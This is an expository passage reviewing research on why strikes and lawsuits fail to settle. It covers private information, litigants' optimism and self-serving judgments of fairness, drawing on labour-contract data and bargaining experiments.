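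Legal limits on wage increases provide another test. In the worked example, a cap of 12 on the union's demand would shorten the necessary strike from half the contract to a fifth, because a rich firm gains less by pretending to be poor. In models with many kinds of firm, more firms also accept the opening demand. The first stage of President Nixon's wage and price controls reduced the share of negotiations with a strike by nearly 5 percentage points, from a base of about 14%. Under Canada's controls in the 1970s, that share fell by 5.7 points and strikes were 24% shorter. Both results fit the theory, but most other explanations would predict them too, because a cap also leaves the parties less to disagree about.

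Bans on replacing strikers help test whether strikes come from private information or from mistakes. If strikes are mistakes, a ban should make them less common, because a firm that cannot hire replacements loses more in a strike, and people take more care to avoid mistakes when they have more to lose. Private-information models predict more strikes, because a ban makes striking more effective for the union. Cramton and Tracy, working with Morley Gunderson, studied Canadian contracts from 1967 to 1993. They found that bans were associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of negotiations with a strike, strikes that lasted 24 days longer, and wages that were 4.4% higher. However, their estimate of the rise in strikes was imprecise, and a study of Canadian manufacturing up to 1985 found that Quebec's ban had no detectable effect on strikes or wages.

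### Whether wages fall as strikes go on

The most direct prediction of the screening and signalling models is that longer strikes end in lower wages, because a firm that holds out longer shows that it is less profitable. This relationship is called the concession schedule. McConnell (1987), in *Strikes, Wages and Private Information*, estimated it from about 3,000 American contracts signed between 1970 and 1981. She compared contracts signed by the same union and employer, and measured the wage as expected real pay over the life of the contract. The wage was 3% lower after a strike of 100 days.

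That slope is fairly flat. On a three-year contract, a firm that sits through a 100-day strike saves 3% of wages over the remaining 995 days, or about 30 days' wages, but loses 100 days of profit. The firm gains from waiting only if its profit, after wages, is less than about 30% of its wage bill, so the slope is believable for a firm with thin margins but not for a very profitable one.

Card looked for the same schedule in Canada and did not find it. He studied 2,258 manufacturing contracts signed by 299 pairs of unions and employers between 1964 and 1985. About 22% of the negotiations involved a strike, and the average strike lasted 54 days. Wages were no lower after a strike than without one, and no lower after a long strike than after a short one. His largest estimate was in the opposite direction, with wages 0.7% higher after strikes of 45 to 89 days, although a difference that size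 could be chance.

Card's own calculations weaken this refutation. With realistic strike frequencies and lengths, the wage after the longest possible strike in his model was only about 1% below the wage without one, and most of his estimates could not rule out so small a difference. Similarly, in the worked example, a 54-day strike takes up about 5% of a three-year contract and would deter a rich firm from pretending to be poor only if the union asked for no more than 10.5.

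His other results fit the theory less well. When prices rose in an industry, both wages and the chance of a strike went up, although the theory predicts fewer strikes at richer firms. A wildcat strike, one held while a contract is still in force, raised the chance of a strike at the next negotiation by about 16 percentage points. The model does not allow for trouble under one contract to carry over into the same two parties' next negotiation.

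Two later studies explain how a falling schedule might be hidden. Workers who can easily find temporary jobs are readier to strike and can hold out for more pay, so strikes and wages rise together in good times. This can cancel out a fall in wages during each strike. A study of Spanish contracts and the Canadian study by Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy found no significant slope when they simply related wages to strikes, but a clear downward slope when they used instrumental variables. This method uses only the differences in strikes caused by something with no direct effect on wages, so it works only if the researchers have found such a cause. It also doesn't explain why McConnell and Card got different answers, since both used the simpler approach.

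*Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats*, also by Cramton and Tracy, offers a different explanation. A firm may build up 30 days of stock before a strike. The strike costs the firm little until the stock runs out, but then its losses grow and the union's bargaining position improves. Meanwhile, the union is lowering its estimate of the firm's profits. The two effects can offset each other, leaving wages level. This explanation reconciles the theory with Card's result, but it also means that a flat schedule no longer counts as evidence against private information. Hicks also expected a falling schedule, so finding one would not be decisive evidence for private information.

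### Fights to the finish in the 1880s

In June 1884 nearly 1,800 coal miners in Ohio's Hocking Valley struck against a wage cut. The owners thought the men could not hold out long, but the strike lasted almost ten months and ended when the miners returned to work on the owners' terms. Geraghty and Wiseman (2007) argue in *Wage Strikes in 1880s America* that such strikes were wars of attrition with uncertainty on both sides. Fewer than 9% of American strikes between 1881 and 1885 ended in compromise, compared with 36% between 1938 and 1941.

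They tested this on 1,108 strikes over wages from 1881 to 1886, taken from a federal survey. Workers won more often where unskilled jobs paid well, where unemployment was low and when the strike began in spring or summer, all of which made a strike easier to endure. They also won more often when a larger share of the workforce walked out and when the firm had more output to lose. Strikes lasted longer when more money was in dispute and when the two sides were evenly matched. The finding that higher costs made a side more likely to lose fits the private-information view, because the theory predicts the reverse for an attrition contest in which each side knows the other's costs exactly.

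The screening model fit the data worse. Across the 2,109 wage strikes with recorded pay, another day on strike lowered the daily wage by less than 0.14 cents. Geraghty and Wiseman calculate that at that rate an average firm would need more than 16 months of lower wages to make up for the output it lost in one day. They overstate the loss somewhat, since a closed firm also saves on wages and materials, but the gap between the loss and the gain from lower wages is very large.

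David Card and Craig Olson argued that these strikes were about whether employers would deal with unions at all, which is hard to settle halfway. If so, compromise should have become more common once unions were legal or had already won a strike in that place and industry. Geraghty and Wiseman found that it became less common, by more than 10 percentage points. They blame mistrust, the lack of impartial arbitrators and thin profits that left little to share.

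The records show the sum in dispute only when wages changed. Geraghty and Wiseman therefore had to leave out failed strikes for a raise and successful strikes against a cut, almost half of all wage strikes, and reweight the rest. Their results also fit any account in which the stronger side tends to win. *What Did Unions Do... An Analysis of Canadian Strike Data, 1901-14* suggests that the right model depends on what the strike is about. The screening model did poorly at explaining how long strikes over matters other than pay lasted, while a model of strike waves with some features of attrition did best for strikes over several issues at once.

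### Opening the books

If strikes happen because the union doubts the firm's figures, a poor firm could open its books to prove them. Once the poorest firms did so, the union would suspect every firm that refused, and the next poorest would have to open their books too. This would continue until only the richest firms had anything to hide, and the union would have nothing left to learn from a strike. Chun and colleagues give the usual reply, that accounts record past profits, not what a firm could afford next year or earn by moving its money elsewhere. But they doubt that the remaining uncertainty is large enough to cause many strikes, because a union can form a good picture from members who see orders, overtime and deliveries every day.

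This objection doesn't apply to Ashenfelter and Johnson's account, in which the union's leaders already know what the firm can pay. The members don't know, and they expect more. A leader who brings them a modest contract risks looking like a sell-out and losing the next union election, so he may prefer to lead a strike he knows will gain little. The members' expectations fall as weeks pass without wages and the firm doesn't raise its offer. The leader signs when the lowest raise they would accept falls to what the firm will pay.

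Ashenfelter and Johnson assumed the speed at which union members' demands fall, rather than deriving it from the members' goals. In their model only the firm plans ahead, choosing between a higher wage now and a lower one after a strike. Chun and colleagues object that this sidesteps the Hicks puzzle, since the union in the model never considers whether it could do better. In their 1992 article Cramton and Tracy treat the model as a private-information theory in which the information gap is within the union, because the leaders know something they can't prove to their own members. Showing the leaders the firm's accounts would then not prevent a strike. Someone would have to persuade the members, who have as much reason to doubt a leader who wants to avoid conflict as the leader has to doubt the firm.

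## The view that both sides expect to win

By the time a lawsuit nears trial, each side has usually seen the other's documents and questioned its witnesses. Little private information should remain, yet some opponents still expect different verdicts from much the same evidence. Writers on litigation often fail to separate two explanations. Verdicts may be hard to forecast, so the two sides make random errors and go to trial when their estimates happen to be far apart. Or each side may overestimate its own chances, so the estimates differ in the same direction in case after case.

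### Scattered forecasts and hopeful forecasts

George Priest and Benjamin Klein published the best-known model of scattered forecasts in 1984. As Kiser, Asher and McShane summarise it in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, the model assumes that both parties estimate the outcome rationally and with equal precision, so mistakes should be split evenly between plaintiffs and defendants.

In the earlier example of a $100,000 claim with costs of $15,000 a side, the case must go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 30 points above the defendant's. Suppose the true chance is 60%, and each side, independently, is equally likely to be 20 points too low, exactly right or 20 points too high. Only one of the nine combinations leads to trial, when the plaintiff's estimate is 80% and the defendant's is 40%. About 11% of such cases therefore go to trial, even though both sides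 are right on average.

If each side also adds ten points in its own favour, the plaintiff's estimate becomes 50%, 70% or 90%, and the defendant's estimate of the plaintiff's chance becomes 30%, 50% or 70%. The two estimates now differ by more than 30 points in three of the nine combinations.

| | Scattered only | Scattered and hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases tried | 11% | 33% |
| Average overestimate of own chance, all cases | 0 points | 10 points |
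| Average overestimate of own chance, tried cases | 20 points | 23 points |

A modest bias toward optimism triples the number of trials but barely changes how overconfident the parties in court look. Even unbiased parties who go to trial seem far too hopeful, because those who underestimated their chances have settled. A researcher who sees only tried cases could therefore hardly tell whether the parties were biased.

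Scatter alone also doesn't explain why the parties keep their forecasts after comparing them. One possible reason is overprecision, which means being too certain that one's own estimate is accurate. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes it from overestimation, an inflated view of one's chance of success. Someone can be overprecise without being biased towards either side. Two such litigants would each blame the disagreement on the other's poor judgment, so their forecasts could remain different even if they were right on average.

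### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found that American lawyers were, overall, overconfident about their own cases. They asked lawyers to pick a case they expected to reach trial within six to twelve months, name the minimum result that would count as a win, and give the probability of achieving that or better. They interviewed the lawyers again once the cases were over. The sample was 481 forecasts from 44 states, about 70% of them in civil cases.

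Lawyers who put their chances at 86% or more met their goals only 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Kiser and colleagues cite an unpublished 1998 paper by three of the researchers on that study, which gave an overall success rate of 56%. Lawyers working for a share of the winnings succeeded in only 42% of their cases, yet they were as confident as the others. The risk of going unpaid for months of work did not make them more realistic.

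Smaller studies had similar results. Elizabeth Loftus and Willem Wagenaar found in 1988 that criminal defence lawyers were overconfident, and found the same in a second group who defended civil claims. A Dutch study showed that criminal lawyers' forecasts were too high but had some predictive value, since the more confident lawyers won somewhat more often.

All the American lawyers in the 2010 study chose cases that were heading for trial. Random errors in lawyers' predictions would be concentrated in such cases. Some of the cases settled before trial, but claims that had settled early were not in the sample. The researchers also dropped 39% of the cases in their first survey because the trial had been postponed until after the study ended.

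Lawyers also choose their cases, and clients choose their lawyers. Suppose a plaintiff consults three equally able lawyers, who estimate her chance of winning at 40%, 60% and 80%, and she hires the most optimistic. If the true chance is 60%, her lawyer's estimate is 20 percentage points too high, even though the three estimates were right on average. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, raises the general objection that any evidence from real cases is hard to interpret because lawyers choose their sides.

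### Rejected settlement offers in California

Kiser and colleagues compared the settlement offers litigants turned down with the results they later got. The study covered 2,054 California civil cases, reported between November 2002 and December 2005, in which the parties failed to settle and a jury, judge or arbitrator decided the claim. The researchers counted a decision error whenever a party did no better at trial than it would have by accepting the opponent's last offer.

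Plaintiffs erred in 61.2% of cases and defendants in 24.3%. In the remaining 14.5%, the award fell between the offer and the demand, so neither side had erred. A plaintiff's error cost $43,100 on average, and a defendant's cost $1,140,000. Plaintiffs who erred had usually turned down a modest offer and then won little or nothing, while defendants who erred sometimes faced enormous verdicts. Earlier studies of California cases by Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud, and by Jeffrey Rachlinski, found that plaintiffs erred in 56% to 65% of cases and defendants in 23% to 26%.

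Kiser and colleagues treat the uneven split as evidence against Priest and Klein. But what they call an error can be identified only after the trial. A plaintiff with a 60% chance of winning $100,000, who would spend $15,000 on a trial, is right to refuse $40,000, because going to court is worth $45,000 to her on average. She still has a 40% chance of losing, and they would then count her refusal as an error.

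The average costs of error also leave out what each side gained when it did better by refusing to settle. Across all the cases, the average award was about $536,000, while the defendant's last offer averaged about $112,000 and the plaintiff's last demand about $667,000. Before legal costs, plaintiffs as a group received much more than they had turned down, and defendants as a group paid less than the plaintiffs had demanded. In medical malpractice cases, plaintiffs won only 19.5% of the time and erred 80.8% of the time, but the average award of $235,000 was more than seven times the average offer of $31,000.

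Those averages depend on a few very large verdicts, and trial costs would reduce the plaintiffs' gain. Even so, the averages don't show that plaintiffs refused because they were too optimistic. Both sides might have preferred a settlement between $112,000 and $667,000 to a trial, and too much optimism may be why neither proposed one. The records contain only the proposals the parties made, so they don't show whether this was the reason.

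California law penalises a party that refuses a formal settlement offer and then does worse at trial. Plaintiffs erred in 83.1% of cases where only the defendant had made such an offer, compared with 61.3% where neither side had. Kiser and colleagues suspect that the penalty encourages gambling. It would do so if both sides were optimistic, because each would expect the other to pay it. But parties may make formal offers mainly to opponents who are already being unreasonable, and the sample includes only failed negotiations, so it omits offers that people sensibly accepted.

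Kiser and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to disputes that settle. Economists can try to infer how hopeful the parties to settled claims were by fitting one model to settled and tried claims together, using data on which claims settled and for how much. Antonio Merlo and Xun Tang did this for medical malpractice in 2019. This approach requires an assumption about how courts would have decided the settled claims, and there are no verdicts to check that assumption against.

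### When chance decides who is on which side

Random assignment avoids both problems. If a coin toss decides who represents the plaintiff, the two groups of lawyers should on average make the same forecast, because they have read the same file and neither chose its side. Researchers can therefore detect bias without knowing the correct answer. As Spamann points out, a systematic difference between the groups means at least one is biased, although it doesn't show which.

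Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, surveyed students at four American law schools after moot-court competitions, in which students argue an invented appeal. The students overwhelmingly believed that the law favoured the side they had been given. Overconfident students tended to get lower marks from their legal writing instructors.

By then those students had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case. Spamann found that the same bias can develop in under an hour. He had 391 law students argue a real insider-trading case, *U.S. v. Newman*, in groups of three, with one student for the government, one for the defendant and one as the judge. Afterwards more than half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers. The judges' predictions fell in between.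 In most semesters the students received their roles 15 to 30 minutes before a ten-minute argument, and the gap was, if anything, larger than in the semester when they had five days.

The size of the bias is less certain than its existence. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) gave 468 students at twelve law schools the file of a motorcycle accident in which the injured rider claimed $150,000. They randomly assigned each student to represent one of the drivers. The students predicted a judge's award, and the most accurate could win gift cards worth $50 or $100.

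Among students who received no warning about bias, those representing the rider predicted an average of $51,500 and those on the other side $43,300. If roles made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Relative to the spread of the students' answers, the gap was a little over half as large as in a 1993 experiment with the same accident and a third as large as in a 1998 follow-up. Stark and Milyavsky had changed several things, such as having students act as lawyers instead of the parties, so they could not say why the bias shrank. Only the 14% of students who most disliked ambiguity showed a clear bias in their predictions.

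The bias is small compared with the spread of predictions in the same data. The students' predictions typically differed from their own group's average by about $34,000. If a trial would cost the two sides $20,000 in total, the predictions follow a bell curve, and students from opposite sides are paired at random, about 40% of the pairs would be too far apart to settle. Without the $8,200 bias, about 34% still would be. Real opponents have months to compare arguments, which should narrow the spread, so these figures exaggerate how often they would fail to settle. But they suggest that a modest bias adds to disagreement that would exist anyway.

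Two findings suggest that the students were not just arguing for their own side. Stark and Milyavsky mention an experiment in which Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner offered students 100 euros for accurately predicting a court's ruling, and the reward did not reduce the bias. Spamann also notes that the bias persists after the role ends, which is hard to explain as mere advocacy.

### Whether overconfidence lowers agreement rates

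Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, tested whether overconfidence itself prevents deals by changing people's confidence before they bargained. They gave half of their 190 subjects an easy general-knowledge quiz and the other half a hard one. People who take an easy quiz tend to overrate how they rank against others, because they forget that everyone else found it easy too. A hard quiz has the opposite effect. The subjects then bargained in pairs over 39 or 20 Swiss francs, depending on how well the two had done. Each pair had ten minutes, and got nothing if they failed to agree.

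After the easy quiz 15% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 4% after the hard one. With 95 pairs, that is about seven failures against two, so a few stubborn people could account for much of the difference. The failures after the easy quiz all came from pairs with the smaller sum, 28% of whom ended with nothing. Every pair with the larger sum agreed, even though their opening proposals were further apart, and most split it equally. Overconfidence made people feel entitled to more in both cases, but they compromised more readily when there was more money to share. The experiment tests the effect of an inflated view of oneself. It is only indirect evidence about optimism over a court's verdict, because the subjects were not forecasting one.

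Dickinson's *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* came closer to the situation of litigants. Pairs who failed to agree received a random outcome, and Dickinson measured what subjects expected it to be. He also measured their attitude to risk, because caution can hide optimism. Suppose disagreement pays either $100 or $200 with equal probability. Someone indifferent to risk would settle for $150. In Dickinson's example, a cautious person would accept about $146, but she would hold out for $150 if she thought the chance of $200 was 54%. Nobody could tell from her offers alone that she was optimistic.

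The average subject was both cautious about risk and optimistic. Optimists were significantly more likely to end in disagreement, but attitude to risk had no clear effect. In the California study, Kiser and colleagues follow Rachlinski in explaining defendants' costly refusals to settle by a taste for gambling when facing a loss. Optimism could produce the same refusals, and case reports contain no measure of either optimism or a taste for gambling.

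### Pessimism

Optimism is common but not universal. Dickinson cites work by Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen that found pessimism in some settings, and the subjects who took Colzani and Santos-Pinto's hard quiz underrated themselves. If litigants react to difficulty in the same way, a lawyer with a complicated case may dwell on its problems and forget that the opposing lawyer has them too. Under the condition for trial, settlement is easier when both sides are pessimistic than when they agree on the odds. If the plaintiff estimates their own chance of winning at 50% and the defendant estimates it at 70%, the room to settle in the $100,000 claim grows from $30,000 to $50,000.

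The usual reply is that legal work pushes people toward optimism. Lawyers have a duty to argue their client's case with conviction, and Loftus and Wagenaar suggested that they need to feel and display confidence to attract and keep clients. The random-assignment results support this, since taking a side was enough to shift students' forecasts. But these results don't rule out pessimism. As Spamann notes, both sides could underestimate the plaintiff's chance of winning, with the plaintiff's lawyer underestimating it less.

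### Learning before the trial

Each side's optimism should fade as evidence comes in. If it does, optimism can better explain why cases settle slowly than why some never settle. Expecting new evidence can also delay settlement, because each side thinks the evidence will persuade the other.

In the $100,000 claim, a plaintiff who puts their own chance of winning at 70% and a defendant who puts it at 50% could both accept any settlement between $55,000 and $65,000. Now suppose a hearing in six months will show both sides the true odds, and waiting for it costs each side $5,000. The plaintiff expects the hearing to confirm 70% and the case to settle afterwards for about $70,000, so the plaintiff won't take less than $65,000 now. The defendant expects to settle for about $50,000 after the hearing, so the defendant won't pay more than $55,000 now. They wait, although they could have settled at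 once if they had expected to learn nothing.

The economist Muhamet Yildiz developed the general argument in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), which models bargainers who are too optimistic about their own bargaining power. In his model, optimism delays agreement only when bargainers also expect the other side to learn, and they still agree in the end. A dispute would go to trial only if the parties learned too slowly or the trial began before the decisive evidence appeared.

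People can be slow to learn about themselves. In *An Unlucky Feeling*, Grossman and Owens gave people feedback on their quiz scores that was accurate on average but included random error. Participants tended to think they had been unlucky and kept overestimating their scores. They were not overconfident about other people's scores, so they could interpret such feedback sensibly when it wasn't about their own ability. A lawyer who loses a case can similarly blame an unpredictable jury, sometimes correctly.

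### Whether experience helps

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found that lawyers with more years in practice did not forecast better. Kiser and colleagues found no clear effect of a lawyer's experience, law school or firm size on decision errors after accounting for the type of case, whether a jury decided it and whether the parties had made formal offers. Lawyers get little feedback to learn from, because most cases settle without a verdict to compare with the forecast.

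Changes in how lawyers prepare for trial do not seem to have helped either. From 1957 onwards, California courts and legislators widened the exchange of evidence between the parties, partly so that each side could see the strengths and weaknesses of the other's case. Yet neither side had erred in 27.2% of tried cases in a sample from 1964, and in only 14.0% in a sample from 2004. Better information may have led parties to settle the more predictable disputes, leaving the less predictable ones for trial. Forecasts could then have improved without any sign of it in the trial records.

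Some lawyers seem to forecast better than others. In the Dutch study, specialists forecast more accurately than general practitioners, and older lawyers more accurately than younger ones, regardless of how long they had practised. Kiser and colleagues also looked at 369 California cases in which a lawyer who worked as a mediator represented one of the parties. Neither side had erred in 21.1% of these cases, compared with 14.5% in the main sample. Mediators see how both sides value a dispute, which may teach them something that representing one side does not. But people who become mediators may already have been more even-handed, and these cases came from a longer period, 1985 to 2006.

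## The view that each side judges fairness in its own favour

Two people can agree on every fact of a dispute, and even on what a judge would decide, and still disagree about what each of them deserves. A court's ruling shows lawyers whether their forecasts were right, but negotiators get no such test of their views about fairness. If each side favours the standard of fairness that pays it more, and would rather bear a loss than accept a deal it thinks unfair, they can fail to agree even when neither is hiding information or overestimating its chances in court.

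### Fair pay for ten hours' work

In 1979 the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people to imagine that two workers had done the same task, one for 7 hours and the other for 10. The 7-hour worker had received $25, and the subjects were asked what would be fair pay for the 10 hours. They said $35.24 on average when they imagined having worked the 10 hours themselves, and $30.29 when they imagined that the other person had.

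Two simple rules may explain the $4.95 difference. Equal pay per hour would give the 10-hour worker $35.71, and equal pay per person would give $25. Subjects' answers were close to the hourly rule when they were the 10-hour worker, and almost exactly halfway between the two rules when someone else was. Thompson and Loewenstein note earlier suggestions that people who put in less effort tend to favour equal shares, while those who put in more favour pay in proportion to effort. Both rules are respectable, so people can choose the one that pays them more without lying.

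In a 1974 experiment with real money, Van Avermaet had people fill in a questionnaire and then split $7 with someone they believed had done similar work. Those who thought they had worked longer and completed more kept $4.68, $1.18 more than half. Those who thought they had done less on both counts kept $3.33, only 17 cents less than half. Thompson and Loewenstein caution that Van Avermaet did not ask for a fair split, so some people may simply have wanted the money.

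Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan showed in 1982 how having more than one standard of fairness can prevent a deal. Two people had to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. An equal split of the tickets is worth $10 to the $20 player and $2.50 to the $5 player, while giving them 20 and 80 tickets is worth $4 to each. The $20 player argued for equal tickets and the $5 player for equal expected winnings. Pairs failed to agree more often when the $5 player knew both prizes. A simple theory that blames disagreement on private information predicts that this knowledge would make agreement more likely, but it also gave the $5 player a good argument for a larger share.

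### Two simulated strikes

Thompson and Loewenstein looked for this bias in wage bargaining. In their first experiment, 42 business students negotiated in pairs, one for a steel company's union and the other for its management. Both read the same five pages about the company. On each simulated day they exchanged written wage offers without talking, and a strike began if they had not agreed after two days. Each dollar of hourly wage above $10 was worth $4 million to the union and cost management $5 million.

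Before bargaining, each student wrote down the wage they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. The average was $10.61 on the union side and $10.46 on the management side. The strikes lasted 7.4 days on average. Under the cost formula in the students' instructions, a seven-day strike cost management about $1.4 million, nearly twice the $750,000 it stood to gain from winning the whole 15-cent difference.

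For the link between each pair's gap and the length of its strike, Thompson and Loewenstein fitted the equation

strike days = 5.4 + 13.6 × gap in dollars

A 15-cent gap between a pair's ideas of a fair wage adds two days to their strike. By the same equation, a pair who agreed on a fair wage would still have had a strike of more than five days. Differences over fairness helped predict which pairs would take longest, but most of the length of the average strike had some other cause.

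In the second experiment, 90 pairs bargained over teachers' salaries, and each side knew the other's gains and strike costs. All but four pairs had a strike. Some pairs read an account of the previous year with facts favouring each side. Only 22% of those pairs settled at $25,000, the midpoint of the possible salaries, compared with 43% of the pairs who had not read the account. Teachers who had read it also thought a higher salary was fair. However, the account did not make strikes significantly longer, so the experiment did not show directly that more information makes a dispute costlier.

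After the talks, the negotiators who had read the account recalled more facts that helped their own side (4.2 on average) than facts that helped the other (3.5). They rated both kinds of recalled fact as equally important. Thompson and Loewenstein concluded that the bias probably comes more from selective memory than from how people weigh the evidence.

Half the pairs said what salary they considered fair before bargaining, and half said so afterwards. The two sides' figures differed by an average of $355 when given before and $170 when given after, and only the answers given beforehand predicted how long the strike would last. This makes it unlikely that people were inventing a standard of fairness to excuse a long dispute. But a stubborn person might both name an ambitious figure as fair and refuse to compromise, in which case their idea of fairness would not be the cause of the strike.

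### The Texas motorcycle case

Loewenstein and Babcock, with the law professor Samuel Issacharoff and the economist Colin Camerer, studied the same question using a lawsuit in which both sides had exactly the same evidence. It was a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) and the lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describe the rules of the experiment.

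One player acted as plaintiff and the other as defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of case material, and each knew the other had them. A Texas judge had read the same pages and set an award of $30,560, which would apply if the players failed to settle. The players did not know the amount. Before bargaining, each privately guessed the award, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000, and named the settlement they thought fair.

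They then had 30 minutes to settle, in six rounds of five minutes. In each round, each player submitted a sealed bid. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each player paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. In the version Autor describes, $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in cash and the defendant started with $10. At the judge's figure, the defendant would pay $3.06.

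Neither side had private information about the case, and the experimenters assigned the roles. But in this series of experiments, plaintiffs' guesses of the award were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. In the first study, published in 1993, pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle. As with the simulated strikes, the gap in guesses may not have caused the failures to settle, since a stubborn player might both expect a favourable award and refuse to give ground.

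### Learning one's role before or after reading

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by the same four researchers, tested whether the bias caused the failures to settle by varying when participants learned their roles. One group learned their roles first, then read the file, guessed the award, named a fair settlement and bargained. The other group read the file and gave both figures before learning their roles, just before bargaining. Among the pairs who learned their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them later.

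Once bargaining began, both groups knew their roles, had read the same evidence and faced the same fees. Stubborn or combative people should have been equally common in each. Only one group had known its side while reading and judging the case, so that knowledge must have caused the extra failures. According to Autor's slides, the order of events no longer seemed to matter once the researchers allowed for differences in the two sides' perceptions. This fits the idea that knowing their roles early prevented people from settling by widening those differences.

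The researchers expected this result because they thought it was easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. But the second group had also written down a moderate figure while still neutral, and having committed to it may explain some of the difference between 28% and 6%. In real disputes, people almost always know their side before they look at the evidence, so the first group's situation is more realistic.

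### How much room the legal fees leave

The legal fees make it possible to calculate how far apart the two players' forecasts can be before no settlement suits both. Each of the first five failures to agree costs each player $5,000, up to a limit of $25,000. A sixth failure sends them to the judge at no further cost. Settling in the first round therefore saves the players a combined $50,000, and each of the first five failures reduces that saving by $10,000. Average legal costs in the 1997 experiment equal the $25,000 limit.

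In that experiment, 26 pairs played the ordinary version of the game, and the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 more than the defendants'. The table shows what happens to a similar pair, in which the plaintiff expects an award of $41,000 and the defendant expects $19,000. It leaves out fees already paid, because neither player can recover them.

| Round | Joint fees still avoidable | Plaintiff's minimum | Defendant's maximum | Room to settle |
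|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $16,000 | $44,000 | $28,000 |
| 2 | $40,000 | $21,000 | $39,000 | $18,000 |
| 3 | $30,000 | $26,000 | $34,000 | $8,000 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $31,000 | $29,000 | none |
| 5 | $10,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 | none |
| 6 | $0 | $41,000 | $19,000 | none |

The gap between the average plaintiff and the average defendant is too small to explain why 9 of the 26 pairs never settled. A pair with that gap has three chances to settle, and the first leaves plenty of room for agreement.

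Some pairs' guesses were much further apart than average. The 1997 experiment also included a second group who first listed the weaknesses in their own case. Across both groups, the ten pairs who failed to settle had guesses $41,800 apart on average. A gap that wide leaves $8,200 of room for a settlement in the first round and none after that, so divergent expectations alone come close to explaining those failures. Ordinary haggling could explain others, because if both players in the table's example bluff for three rounds, no later settlement can suit both.

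Ideas of fairness can prevent a deal even when both sides would gain from one. Suppose the plaintiff thinks $41,000 is fair and refuses anything below $35,000 whatever the refusal costs, while the defendant thinks $19,000 is fair and refuses to pay more than $25,000. They can't settle in any round, although a first-round deal at $30,000 would leave each of them $14,000 better off than they expect to be after seeing the judge. In Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, Loewenstein explains that people will often take a loss rather than accept a payoff they consider unfair. The Texas experiments do not measure how many negotiations failed for this reason, because a player's role can shift both their forecast of the judge's award and their idea of fairness in the same direction.

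Refusing was cheap in the cash version. Each failed round cost a player 50 cents, and failing to settle at all cost $2.50 in fees. Babcock and colleagues reply that results were similar when players earned points toward a course grade instead of money, but one class exercise is also a small stake. Higher stakes may leave people just as biased but more willing to settle. Engel and Glöckner's 100-euro reward did not reduce the bias, while Colzani and Santos-Pinto's pairs all agreed when the sum was larger.

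### A smaller effect in 2019

In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading the case, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. Stark and Milyavsky, using the same accident, had also found a smaller bias in students' forecasts than the original experiment did.

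Hippel and Hoeppner call their replication a success because the effect went in the same direction. But they also ran a Bayesian analysis, which gives more probability to hypotheses that better predict the new results. It gave most of the probability to the hypothesis that learning one's role early has no effect. That doesn't prove the effect is zero. If learning one's role early caused one extra failure in every 25 pairs, for example, the results would look more like no effect than like the original study's one extra failure in every four or five. But an effect that small would matter much less as an explanation of real disputes.

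Players who knew their role early gave more weight to the legal arguments for their own side, and this accounted for the whole effect of early knowledge on failure to settle. The finding seems to conflict with Thompson and Loewenstein's, whose negotiators rated both sides' facts as equally important, but those negotiators rated only the facts they could remember, which already favoured their own side. In the original Texas design, players rated a fixed list of 16 arguments, eight for each side, so they also had to judge arguments they might have forgotten.

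The evidence that biased weighing of the arguments causes disagreement is weaker than the evidence for the effect of role order. Experimenters can control when people learn their roles, but not how they weigh the arguments. Another weakness is that players in the original design rated the arguments after bargaining. A player who had just paid $25,000 in fees had a reason to insist that their case was strong, so some of the biased weighing could be a result of failing to agree.

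### Teachers and school boards in Pennsylvania

In 1996 Babcock, Loewenstein and Wang published a study of people who negotiate real contracts. According to Scientific American, they wrote to school-board presidents and heads of teachers' unions to ask which other districts each side considered comparable to its own. They then examined whether disagreement about this was associated with strikes.

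Both sides can defend a salary by pointing to what similar districts pay, so the choice of districts matters. Suppose four nearby districts pay $44,000, $46,000, $50,000 and $52,000. One is the same size, another has the same tax base, and the other two lie along the same commuter line. The union can average the two highest salaries and call $51,000 fair, while the board can average the two lowest and call $45,000 fair. Both sides report the salaries accurately but, as in Messick and Sentis's experiment, they disagree because each chooses whichever of several reasonable standards favours it most.

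Babcock and Loewenstein report that both sides judged fairness in their own favour, and that this bias affected the likelihood of strikes. Babcock and colleagues cite the study as evidence that even experienced negotiators have this bias.

One of Autor's several objections is that the union heads and board presidents may have answered strategically, repeating the comparisons they use at the bargaining table. Dezső and Loewenstein (2019), in *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, distinguish two kinds of negotiator who would give the same answer. One knows the claim is not fair and will drop it to avoid an expensive impasse. The other sincerely believes it and refuses to compromise. If every union head had been of the first kind, we would have less reason to expect a link between strikes and the gap between the two lists. The link therefore favours sincere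 belief, though not decisively, because a union preparing for a strike might also choose bold comparisons.

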